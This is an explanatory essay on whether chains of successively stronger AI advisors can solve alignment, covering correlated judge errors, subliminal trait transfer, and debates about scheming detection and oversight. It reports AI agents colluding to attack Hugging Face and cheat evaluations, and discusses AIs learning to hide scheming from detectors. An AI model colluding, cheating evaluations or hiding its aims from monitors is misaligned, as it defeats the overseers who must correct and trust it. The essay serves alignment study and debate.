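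The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% against 41%.

Kim and colleagues showed that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself. It also rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong, so it underrates models that are more accurate. In a chain, the lower advisor might mark the middle advisor down for warning about lead in kitchen taps.

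### Programs that people wrote separately

Shared training is not the only cause of shared mistakes. Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently.

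Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it through a million more. Six programs never failed, and the others all succeeded more than 99% of the time.

But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then all occurred at both universities. Some students had forgotten one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Four had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves,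 which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people who have never met get them wrong in the same way. They concluded that using several versions of a program may still help, but less than the theory of independent failures predicts, and they warned that the result might not apply to other programs. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

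Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that N-version programming has become popular again because AI makes it easy to write many versions of a program. The experiment suggests that even AIs with nothing in common would share some blind spots on hard questions, such as what a new disinfectant does to sixty-year-old pipes.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

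An AI can also pick up traits from another AI through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They throw away any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student then often names the owl as its favourite animal.

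The strength of the effect depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The student did not pick up the trait when they trained the whole model, and the trait mostly disappeared if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing.

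Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in one test with a teacher model that favored cats. The student named the cat 87% of the time when trained with the smallest LoRA add-on, but only 3% when the whole model was trained. With far more data, whole-model training passed on the trait too. Tang, Anand and Paulo also transmitted traits without LoRA in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). The effect therefore looks real, though it is easy to weaken.

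Tang and colleagues also tested how much a common origin matters. When teacher and student started as the same small model, the student acquired the preference in 97% of runs, and its probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of training data, the student acquired the preference in 19% of runs, and the probability typically rose by less than one point.

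In another common kind of training, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. With this method, students that shared an origin with their teacher didn't consistently pick up more of its traits, so developers can't rely on choosing an unrelated teacher to keep its traits out of the student.

A reviewer could read every answer that a successor trained on and still miss a trait that the answers carry. But these experiments mostly involved small models and simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, so they don't show that something as complicated as scheming would transfer the same way.

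AIs with a common origin may also act together on purpose. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 95% of the attackers ran the same internal model. The incident therefore shows that copies of one model can work together to cheat on a test, but not that advisors from different developers would do so or that isolated advisors make the same mistakes.

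### Making advisors differ

Using advisors from different companies may do little to prevent shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests of six leading models, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and at 0.40 among three models from Google. Giving smaller judge models a different style of instructions did not change how much their errors overlapped on the main set of questions.

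Even a different kind of system may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a decision model, an alternative to a language-model judge, was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. When several AIs disagree with the official answer, that answer is sometimes wrong, but this probably doesn't explain nearly all 82 cases.

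Better ways of counting votes don't solve the problem either. The standard methods Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost because its members weren't independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one.

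Mixing strong and weak models looks more promising. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of the leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of five much smaller ones. The six leading models counted as 1.9 independent judges, and adding the small models raised that to 3.8. These figures imply that a small model would typically be right on more than half of the pairs that a leading model got wrong, but wrong on about a third of the pairs that the leading model got right. A weak advisor is therefore more useful for raising questions than for settling them, and someone has to deal with its many false alarms.

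The bootstrapping argument depends on small steps in ability along the chain of mentors, but advisors that are close in ability probably make more of the same mistakes. The low correlation was between leading models and small ones that were right only about two-thirds of the time, which is a very large gap in ability.

Evidence that doesn't come from an AI is the best protection. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters, compared with 0.77 among models, so a few experienced engineers could add more than another AI would. A laboratory test of water from kitchen taps is even better, because it doesn't depend on what anyone has read. The engineer would have to order such tests on randomly chosen streets whatever her advisors recommended, because advisors that overlook old plumbing wouldn't suggest them.

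She could also measure how much two advisors' mistakes overlap. Hossain and colleagues recommend doing this with a small set of examples with trusted answers. Suppose she plants 200 faults in old plans and each advisor misses 20. If their mistakes are independent, they should share about two misses. If they share 13, the correlation between their misses is about 0.6, and the second advisor adds little.

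This covers only faults people already know how to plant. It also can't establish that two advisors almost never fail together. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Knight and Leveson suggested copying hardware designers, who look for ways their parts could fail together and change the design to prevent them. For a chain, that might mean training one advisor on records from cities where tap water went bad, instead of hoping a different developer happened to include them.

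### When similarity helps

Similar advisors may misunderstand each other less often. Two models from one family, for example, would probably agree on whether "standard conditions" includes districts with lead pipes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers some indirect support. Researchers can extract the pattern of internal activity that goes with a trait, and such patterns match text from the same model more reliably than text from another model. A model from the same family might therefore detect signs of a trait in an advisor's output that an unrelated model would miss.

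However, two scheming advisors could use the same channel to pass signals that nobody else noticed. Goel and colleagues mention that similarity could help AI agents cooperate, but could also help them scheme together.

Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong training described earlier, using 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The strong student gained more when its mistakes were less like its weak teacher's. Part of the gain came from information that only the teacher had. The student correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher got right but that a copy of the student, trained on correct answers instead, got wrong.

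It therefore seems sensible to use similar AIs to carry messages and different ones to check the work. The city could take its middle and upper advisors from one developer, so that they lose less of the engineer's meaning. Before a district switched to chloramine, an unrelated AI would review the plan and a laboratory would test tap water from a trial street.

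## Does a chain of advisors solve the alignment problem or move it?

A chain of advisors moves the alignment problem to the first AI in the chain. That is progress if this AI is easier to align than a superintelligence, and researchers disagree about whether it is. The rest of the chain depends on the lower advisor's opinion that the middle advisor is trustworthy, which a laboratory can't test the way it can test the lower advisor's claims about tap water.

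According to the relocation objection, the move achieves nothing. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made an early version of it in 2013. Writing as RobbBB, he argued that people "can't pass the entire buck to the AI", because only an AI they had already made safe would be safe to ask for help with safety. In full, the objection has four premises and two conclusions:

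1. The first AI is useful only if it can do some alignment work better than people can, such as judging whether a more capable AI is trustworthy.
2. People get this AI by training it on their own judgements, or by choosing the candidate whose work looks best to them.
3. People often can't tell good alignment work from bad.
4. Training or choosing on poor judgements produces an AI that is good at winning approval, which may not make it good at alignment.
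5. People therefore have no good reason to trust the first AI's judgement.
6. Every later AI depends on that judgement, so a longer chain doesn't help.

Suppose the engineer has two candidates for the lower advisor. One gives clear, reassuring reasons for trusting the middle advisor, and the other raises an obscure doubt. If she can't tell which is right, she will probably pick the reassuring one.

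Premise 3 is hard to deny, since experienced researchers contradict one another about basic questions in alignment and can't all be right. Premises 2 and 4 are weaker. People can also use evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as experiments, proofs and planted faults. How an AI behaves after training on imperfect judgements is partly an empirical question, and students in the weak-to-strong experiments often did better than their teachers.

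### Garbage in, garbage out

Yudkowsky pressed this objection in 2025 in the comments on Clymer's post about handing safety research to AI (LessWrong, *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*). He asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI to report good ones. He wanted one simple principle that gets around "garbage in, garbage out", the programming rule that bad input produces bad output.

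Yudkowsky's example was Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which he described as believing in 2020 that human-level AI would arrive around 2050. Suppose the funder wanted an AI that would honestly say if this belief came from social conformity, but could train it only on the funder's own material. Whenever the funder held an essay contest to find its mistakes, the judges gave the prize to somebody who said there was even less to worry about. He asked how anyone could use those verdicts to produce an AI with better opinions than the judges. Other commenters thought he had misrepresented the forecast, which gave a wide range of dates, but the puzzle would be the same with an invented funder.

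He accepted that people can often train an AI to solve a problem if they can check whether it has been solved. But he objected that, without a reliable check, the AI learns to exploit the judges' mistakes.

Clymer agreed that training AIs to repeat people's current opinions would go badly. He would instead train them to imitate how people improve their opinions. Developers would give a candidate AI new evidence and see whether it changed its mind as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. If it did, and had no hidden aims, he would expect its long-run conclusions to be about as good as the ones those people would reach with much more time.

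Developers can test this answer on settled questions, which makes it better than it may seem. For instance, they could show a candidate the early evidence from an old case of lead poisoning and see how quickly it worked out the cause. But the judges in Yudkowsky's example were bad at responding to arguments, and an AI that learned to change its mind the way they did would have the same fault. Clymer's method requires someone to pick people who would eventually get the answer right.

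Yudkowsky also doubted that the first AI in Clymer's chain could be safe. That AI simulates a top researcher, and Yudkowsky thought any AI able to play him convincingly would already be dangerous. He asked whether the plan amounted to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, with the people at the bottom really running a government. Clymer said yes, if "controlling" was changed to "creating", because his chain passes on trust rather than control.

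That change answers part of the objection, because someone with an IQ of 60 who could not restrain a hostile genius might not need to restrain a friendly one. They would still have to tell which kind they had created. Clymer said he wouldn't be surprised if simulated researchers turned out dangerous by default.

### After the alarm

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, warned Clymer that if developers do catch the first AI scheming, training away the signs may only teach it to hide better. He considers this very nearly the whole alignment problem. To him, Clymer's post was like a plan for a nuclear reactor that describes the cooling towers but not how to stop the uranium from going critical.

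Another commenter suggested never training against the detector. Developers would use it only to accept or reject finished AIs, and would try a different training method after each rejection. To see why this is better, suppose that 20 of every 100 training methods produce an honest AI and the rest produce schemers, and that the detector catches 90% of schemers and never flags an honest AI. Rejecting the flagged AIs leaves 20 honest ones and 8 schemers, so 71% of those that pass are honest. If developers instead trained the 72 flagged AIs until they passed, all 100 would pass and only 20% would be honest.

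The result depends heavily on how common honest AIs are to begin with. If only one method in 100 produces an honest AI, the same detector lets through about ten schemers for every honest one. Habryka would be very surprised if the first simulated researcher were not scheming, whereas Clymer is unsure how common scheming will be. The detector may also get worse with use, because developers who keep looking for methods that pass are selecting for schemers it misses.

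A third commenter proposed that developers stop training, quarantine the AI that schemed, and have earlier AIs study it. This could help if the earlier AIs are honest, but it also gives them a harder research problem than the one they started with.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, was among those who doubted that several researchers with three months each could do the work of one with six months. He granted that developers could avoid the problem by giving each worker a trivial step, such as one of the basic operations in a computer chip. But a system built from safe parts isn't necessarily safe, and a worker that performs one such operation doesn't know what the whole system is doing.

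Yudkowsky had argued this at length in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. He adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person in a room follows rules for answering messages in Chinese without understanding Chinese. The room as a whole may give excellent answers, but the person can't influence what it orders from a Chinese restaurant. In the same way, a thousand honest assistants could each spend a day on one small calculation about chloramine. If none of them sees that the results add up to lead in kitchen taps, their good intentions can't prevent that outcome.

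He asked how a group of agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that requires calculus, if they know only arithmetic and each stops working after a day, which is long enough to learn algebra. He didn't see how they could do it without running a larger program that none of them understood. Nothing would then make that program share their aims.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents could together run a harmful program. But he argued that this requires something in the system to be searching for plans that serve harmful aims. His method was to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in ways that add ability without adding a dangerous search, and repeat. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far people can split thinking into parts, and he wanted to settle it with experiments.

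Later experiments have mostly supported Yudkowsky on questions whose evidence is scattered. Ought's judges, who each saw one step of an argument about a film review, missed what only a reader of the whole review would notice. But tasks no longer have to be split into such small pieces. OpenAI's agents already finish some tasks that would take a person most of a working day, and an agent that can read the whole pipe survey has a much better chance of noticing the lead.

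### Does the first step need a safe superintelligence?

It is easier to check that an AI's work does what people asked for than to check that it does nothing else. In Yudkowsky's example, people ask for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and get one that also makes the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals. They can easily test whether it solves the cube, but they may never think to look for the signals.

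A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would do only what she would do. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting part of Christiano's approach but thought it required far too much ability. Building a Go program that beats the 19th-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play scholars can't distinguish from his. An AI that could imitate a person perfectly would probably be more capable than any person, so developers would need a safe superintelligence before they could start.

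Christiano replied that he hoped to make imitations whose mistakes would make them less capable but not dangerous, rather than relying on perfect imitation. This requires an overseer that can detect harmful side effects by looking at how the AI reached its decision, and ways to find the situations in which an AI would behave worst. He said that if somebody convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

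In Christiano's scheme, the overseer is a team that includes many copies of the previous AI, so it should be more capable than the AI it trains. This is an advantage over a chain in which each advisor has to judge a more capable one. However, people still have to get the first AI right, and the team is more capable only if its members can combine what they know.

Both men also thought a safe method must not be much slower than unsafe ones, or somebody else would build a dangerous AI first. Yudkowsky wanted the slowdown to be closer to a factor of 20 than a factor of a million. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

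### What the extra links contribute

Christiano used AlphaGo, the Go program, as his model for how small improvements could build up. AlphaGo looks ahead from a position, trains a neural network to predict what that search would find, and searches again with the better network. Yudkowsky answered that this works because the rules of Go decide who won. A program trained only on its own evaluations of its moves could get no better than those evaluations allowed. Christiano accepted a similar limit on his method, which can do no better than a person who thinks for as long as she likes. He expects that people who think for long enough will reach good enough answers.

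Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the repetition itself. He argued that engineers have to understand flight well enough to build an aeroplane, and can't get one by building birds and joining them into ever larger platforms. Similarly, if voters elected people slightly smarter than themselves, who elected people slightly smarter again, the government at the top would not necessarily be honest. Someone would still have to know how to keep politicians honest, and with that knowledge the voters might not need the chain.

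This seems too strong as a general rule. People built precise machine tools by using rougher tools to make better ones, and nobody could have gone straight from a hand file to a modern lathe. But the toolmakers could measure whether each new part was more accurate. The analogy with voters fits better when nobody can measure trustworthiness that way.

A commenter on Clymer's post made a related point after working with a series of increasingly capable models. Each stronger model asked about details of the request that neither the person nor the weaker model had thought to specify. The strongest model doesn't need to ask a weaker one if it can work out what the person wants, and if it can't, the weaker one will usually do worse. The commenter granted that weaker models might still add information. For example, the engineer's own advisor might remember the flood that destroyed the pipe records.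 That is a reason to preserve what people have said, but it doesn't show that intermediate advisors are good judges.

### Godzilla and Mega-Godzilla

Wentworth's best-known criticism of using one AI to control another is *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), named after a joke that asking software to correct hardware errors is like asking Godzilla to save Japan from Mega-Godzilla. Plans always run into unexpected problems, and he thinks people could not recover from the ones that arise when they rely on a dangerous AI to stop a worse one.

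Another reader pointed out that software at his company corrects hardware errors all the time, using extra stored data to detect and rebuild damaged files. This is a fair reply to the joke, but less reassuring about AI, because a program can check exactly whether a file has changed, and a failing disk doesn't try to make its errors look like good data.

In a comment on *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth clarified that he objected mainly to plans that rely on one AI saving people from another as the primary method of alignment. He thought such a plan might have a decent chance if people had very good tools for understanding what happens inside an AI, or might at least fail in ways they could detect beforehand. The plan's success would then depend mostly on those tools.

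In *Utilizing AI for alignment*, a critic called Eli told Wentworth that he was most optimistic about using weaker AIs to align stronger ones. He pointed out that alignment researchers already relied on AI whenever they used Google Search. That shows AI can help with alignment work, but a researcher who searches for a paper still decides for herself whether it is right. Relying on AI risks moving the alignment problem to the AI when she can no longer make that judgment.

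Moving the problem could also make it worse. A reply to *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* warned that a war between aligned and unaligned AIs might be worse for people than a single unaligned AI, which might have some reason to keep humans alive.

### When moving a problem is progress

Mathematicians often make progress by moving a problem. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. This gave Andrew Wiles a problem he could work on, and he finished the proof in 1994. The move would have been useless if the conjecture had been impossible to prove. Defenders of chains therefore have to show that people can align the first AI, and that the rest of the chain would then be aligned too.

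Clymer argues that people can evaluate weaker AIs more easily than superintelligent ones. Once people have a trustworthy AI, it can do much of the remaining research. Six months at ten times human speed would produce five years of work. The AI could also study the systems it was trying to align, while researchers today have to guess what those systems will be like.

He also suggests a way to check research too long for anyone to read. AIs would set it out so that a person could check each claim separately, given its stated assumptions. People would read samples, with automatic monitors flagging suspicious parts, and a test team would plant errors to see whether the process caught them. This should work well for mistakes visible in one place, but less well for a missing pipe survey, which nobody can find by checking the claims that are there.

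Christiano has a different reason for optimism about small steps. Yudkowsky often compares training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but did not make them care about that as a goal. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't directed at producing any particular goal, so a better comparison is breeding animals to be docile. He later imagined people breeding humans for friendliness, with the smartest of the friendly ones always in charge of the programme. This programme is a chain of mentors, and he thought it might not break down until far beyond current human ability. The comparison is less reassuring because breeders have no experience with animals that know which behaviour the breeders are selecting for.

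Christiano also argued in 2018 that an overseer need not be perfect. Its job is to find a situation in which the next AI would behave dangerously. If it fails one time in ten, developers can run it four times, and if the attempts are independent, all four would fail only once in 10,000 times. A questioner objected that the overseer might do well on nearly every AI except the one it was checking. Christiano proposed continuing to train the overseer on that AI. If the overseer still couldn't learn to find the danger, he thought the method would fail anyway.

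Greenblatt largely agrees with the objection about where the difficulty lies, since he guesses that the hardest part comes before the chain begins. He still sees a benefit, because people could let the first AIs decide whether to trust anything smarter.

### Starting with work that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of safely automating alignment research, though he accepts that there are many ways to fail. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he proposes that AIs first do a huge amount of alignment research that people can test by experiment. People would then use the results to help them automate the rest safely. He calls the rest conceptual research, and in a comment in *All of Joe Carlsmith's Comments + Replies*, he defines it as research where neither experiments nor formal methods can settle whether it is right.

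This weakens premise 2 of the objection, because people would choose the first AIs partly by results. Evidence for the first stage is already good. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced each fault, kept working in new kinds of test and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than ideas from experienced researchers. In all ten cases, though, the agents had a score to improve, and the second stage begins when no such score is available.

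A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that automating research favours capabilities over alignment. Developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue or electricity production, but they can evaluate alignment only by their own fallible judgement. They also may not be able to recover from a failed attempt to align an AI, as they could from a failed attempt to make one more capable. If alignment research is inherently harder to automate, extra effort won't remove the difference.

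Even honest AIs could mislead people at the second stage. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people systematically misjudge. In their model, copies of one AI work with human researchers to estimate the probability that the next AI is not scheming. If all the evidence contains the same kind of mistake, the estimate can be convincing and badly wrong. Detecting dishonest AIs doesn't answer this version of the relocation objection, which doesn't depend on any AI scheming.

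### What people would still have to solve

Supporters and critics largely agree on which problems people must solve before a chain can begin. They disagree about how hard those problems are.

| Problem left to people | Supporters | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Making the first AI honest | Clymer: the main task, and one that experiments can make progress on | Yudkowsky: an AI able to stand in for a top researcher would already be dangerous |
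| Detecting scheming and responding to it | Clymer: check one detection method with another; Carlsmith: prevent scheming, or get safe work even from schemers | Habryka: developers mostly won't know whether they have removed the scheming or hidden it |
| Judging work that nobody can check | Carlsmith: begin with checkable research; Greenblatt: develop and test good judgement specifically | Yudkowsky: training exploits the judges' mistakes; Bowkis and colleagues: honest AIs can also mislead |
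| Combining safe parts into a safe whole | Christiano: combine them without adding a dangerous search | Wentworth: safety doesn't generally carry over from the parts to the whole |

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Developers can measure how well AIs trained on checkable tasks do on questions whose known answers are hidden from the AIs. They can plant schemers and count how many their detectors catch, although a planted schemer may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. They can also test how well groups of AIs do work that no member understands as a whole. But nobody can safely run the most important experiment, which is to put a possible schemer in charge of its successor.

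Other disagreements are about who has to prove what. Yudkowsky compared long, complicated safety plans with designs for perpetual-motion machines, whose inventors lose track of the step that can't work. A commenter objected that physics rules out perpetual motion, while nobody has shown that safe automated alignment research is impossible. Yudkowsky replied that he was asking what the plan was, not claiming that such research was impossible.

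Each position is reasonable for a different decision. An idea can deserve funding long before anyone knows whether it works, and in 2018 Yudkowsky himself recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Relying on a chain requires stronger support. A city that switches its whole water supply on an AI's advice needs evidence that the advice is good, not just the lack of a proof that it must be bad.

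The two sides also compare the chain with different alternatives. Clymer asks whether handing over would be safer than keeping people in charge of AIs they can no longer follow. Yudkowsky would rather nobody built superintelligence in the near or medium term and people used the time to make humans more intelligent. This also leaves alignment to more capable successors, but they would be human, and he has more reason to trust their values at the start. One critic on the page where Yudkowsky commented doubted that their values deserve more trust, because people often show little compassion for animals they consider less intelligent.
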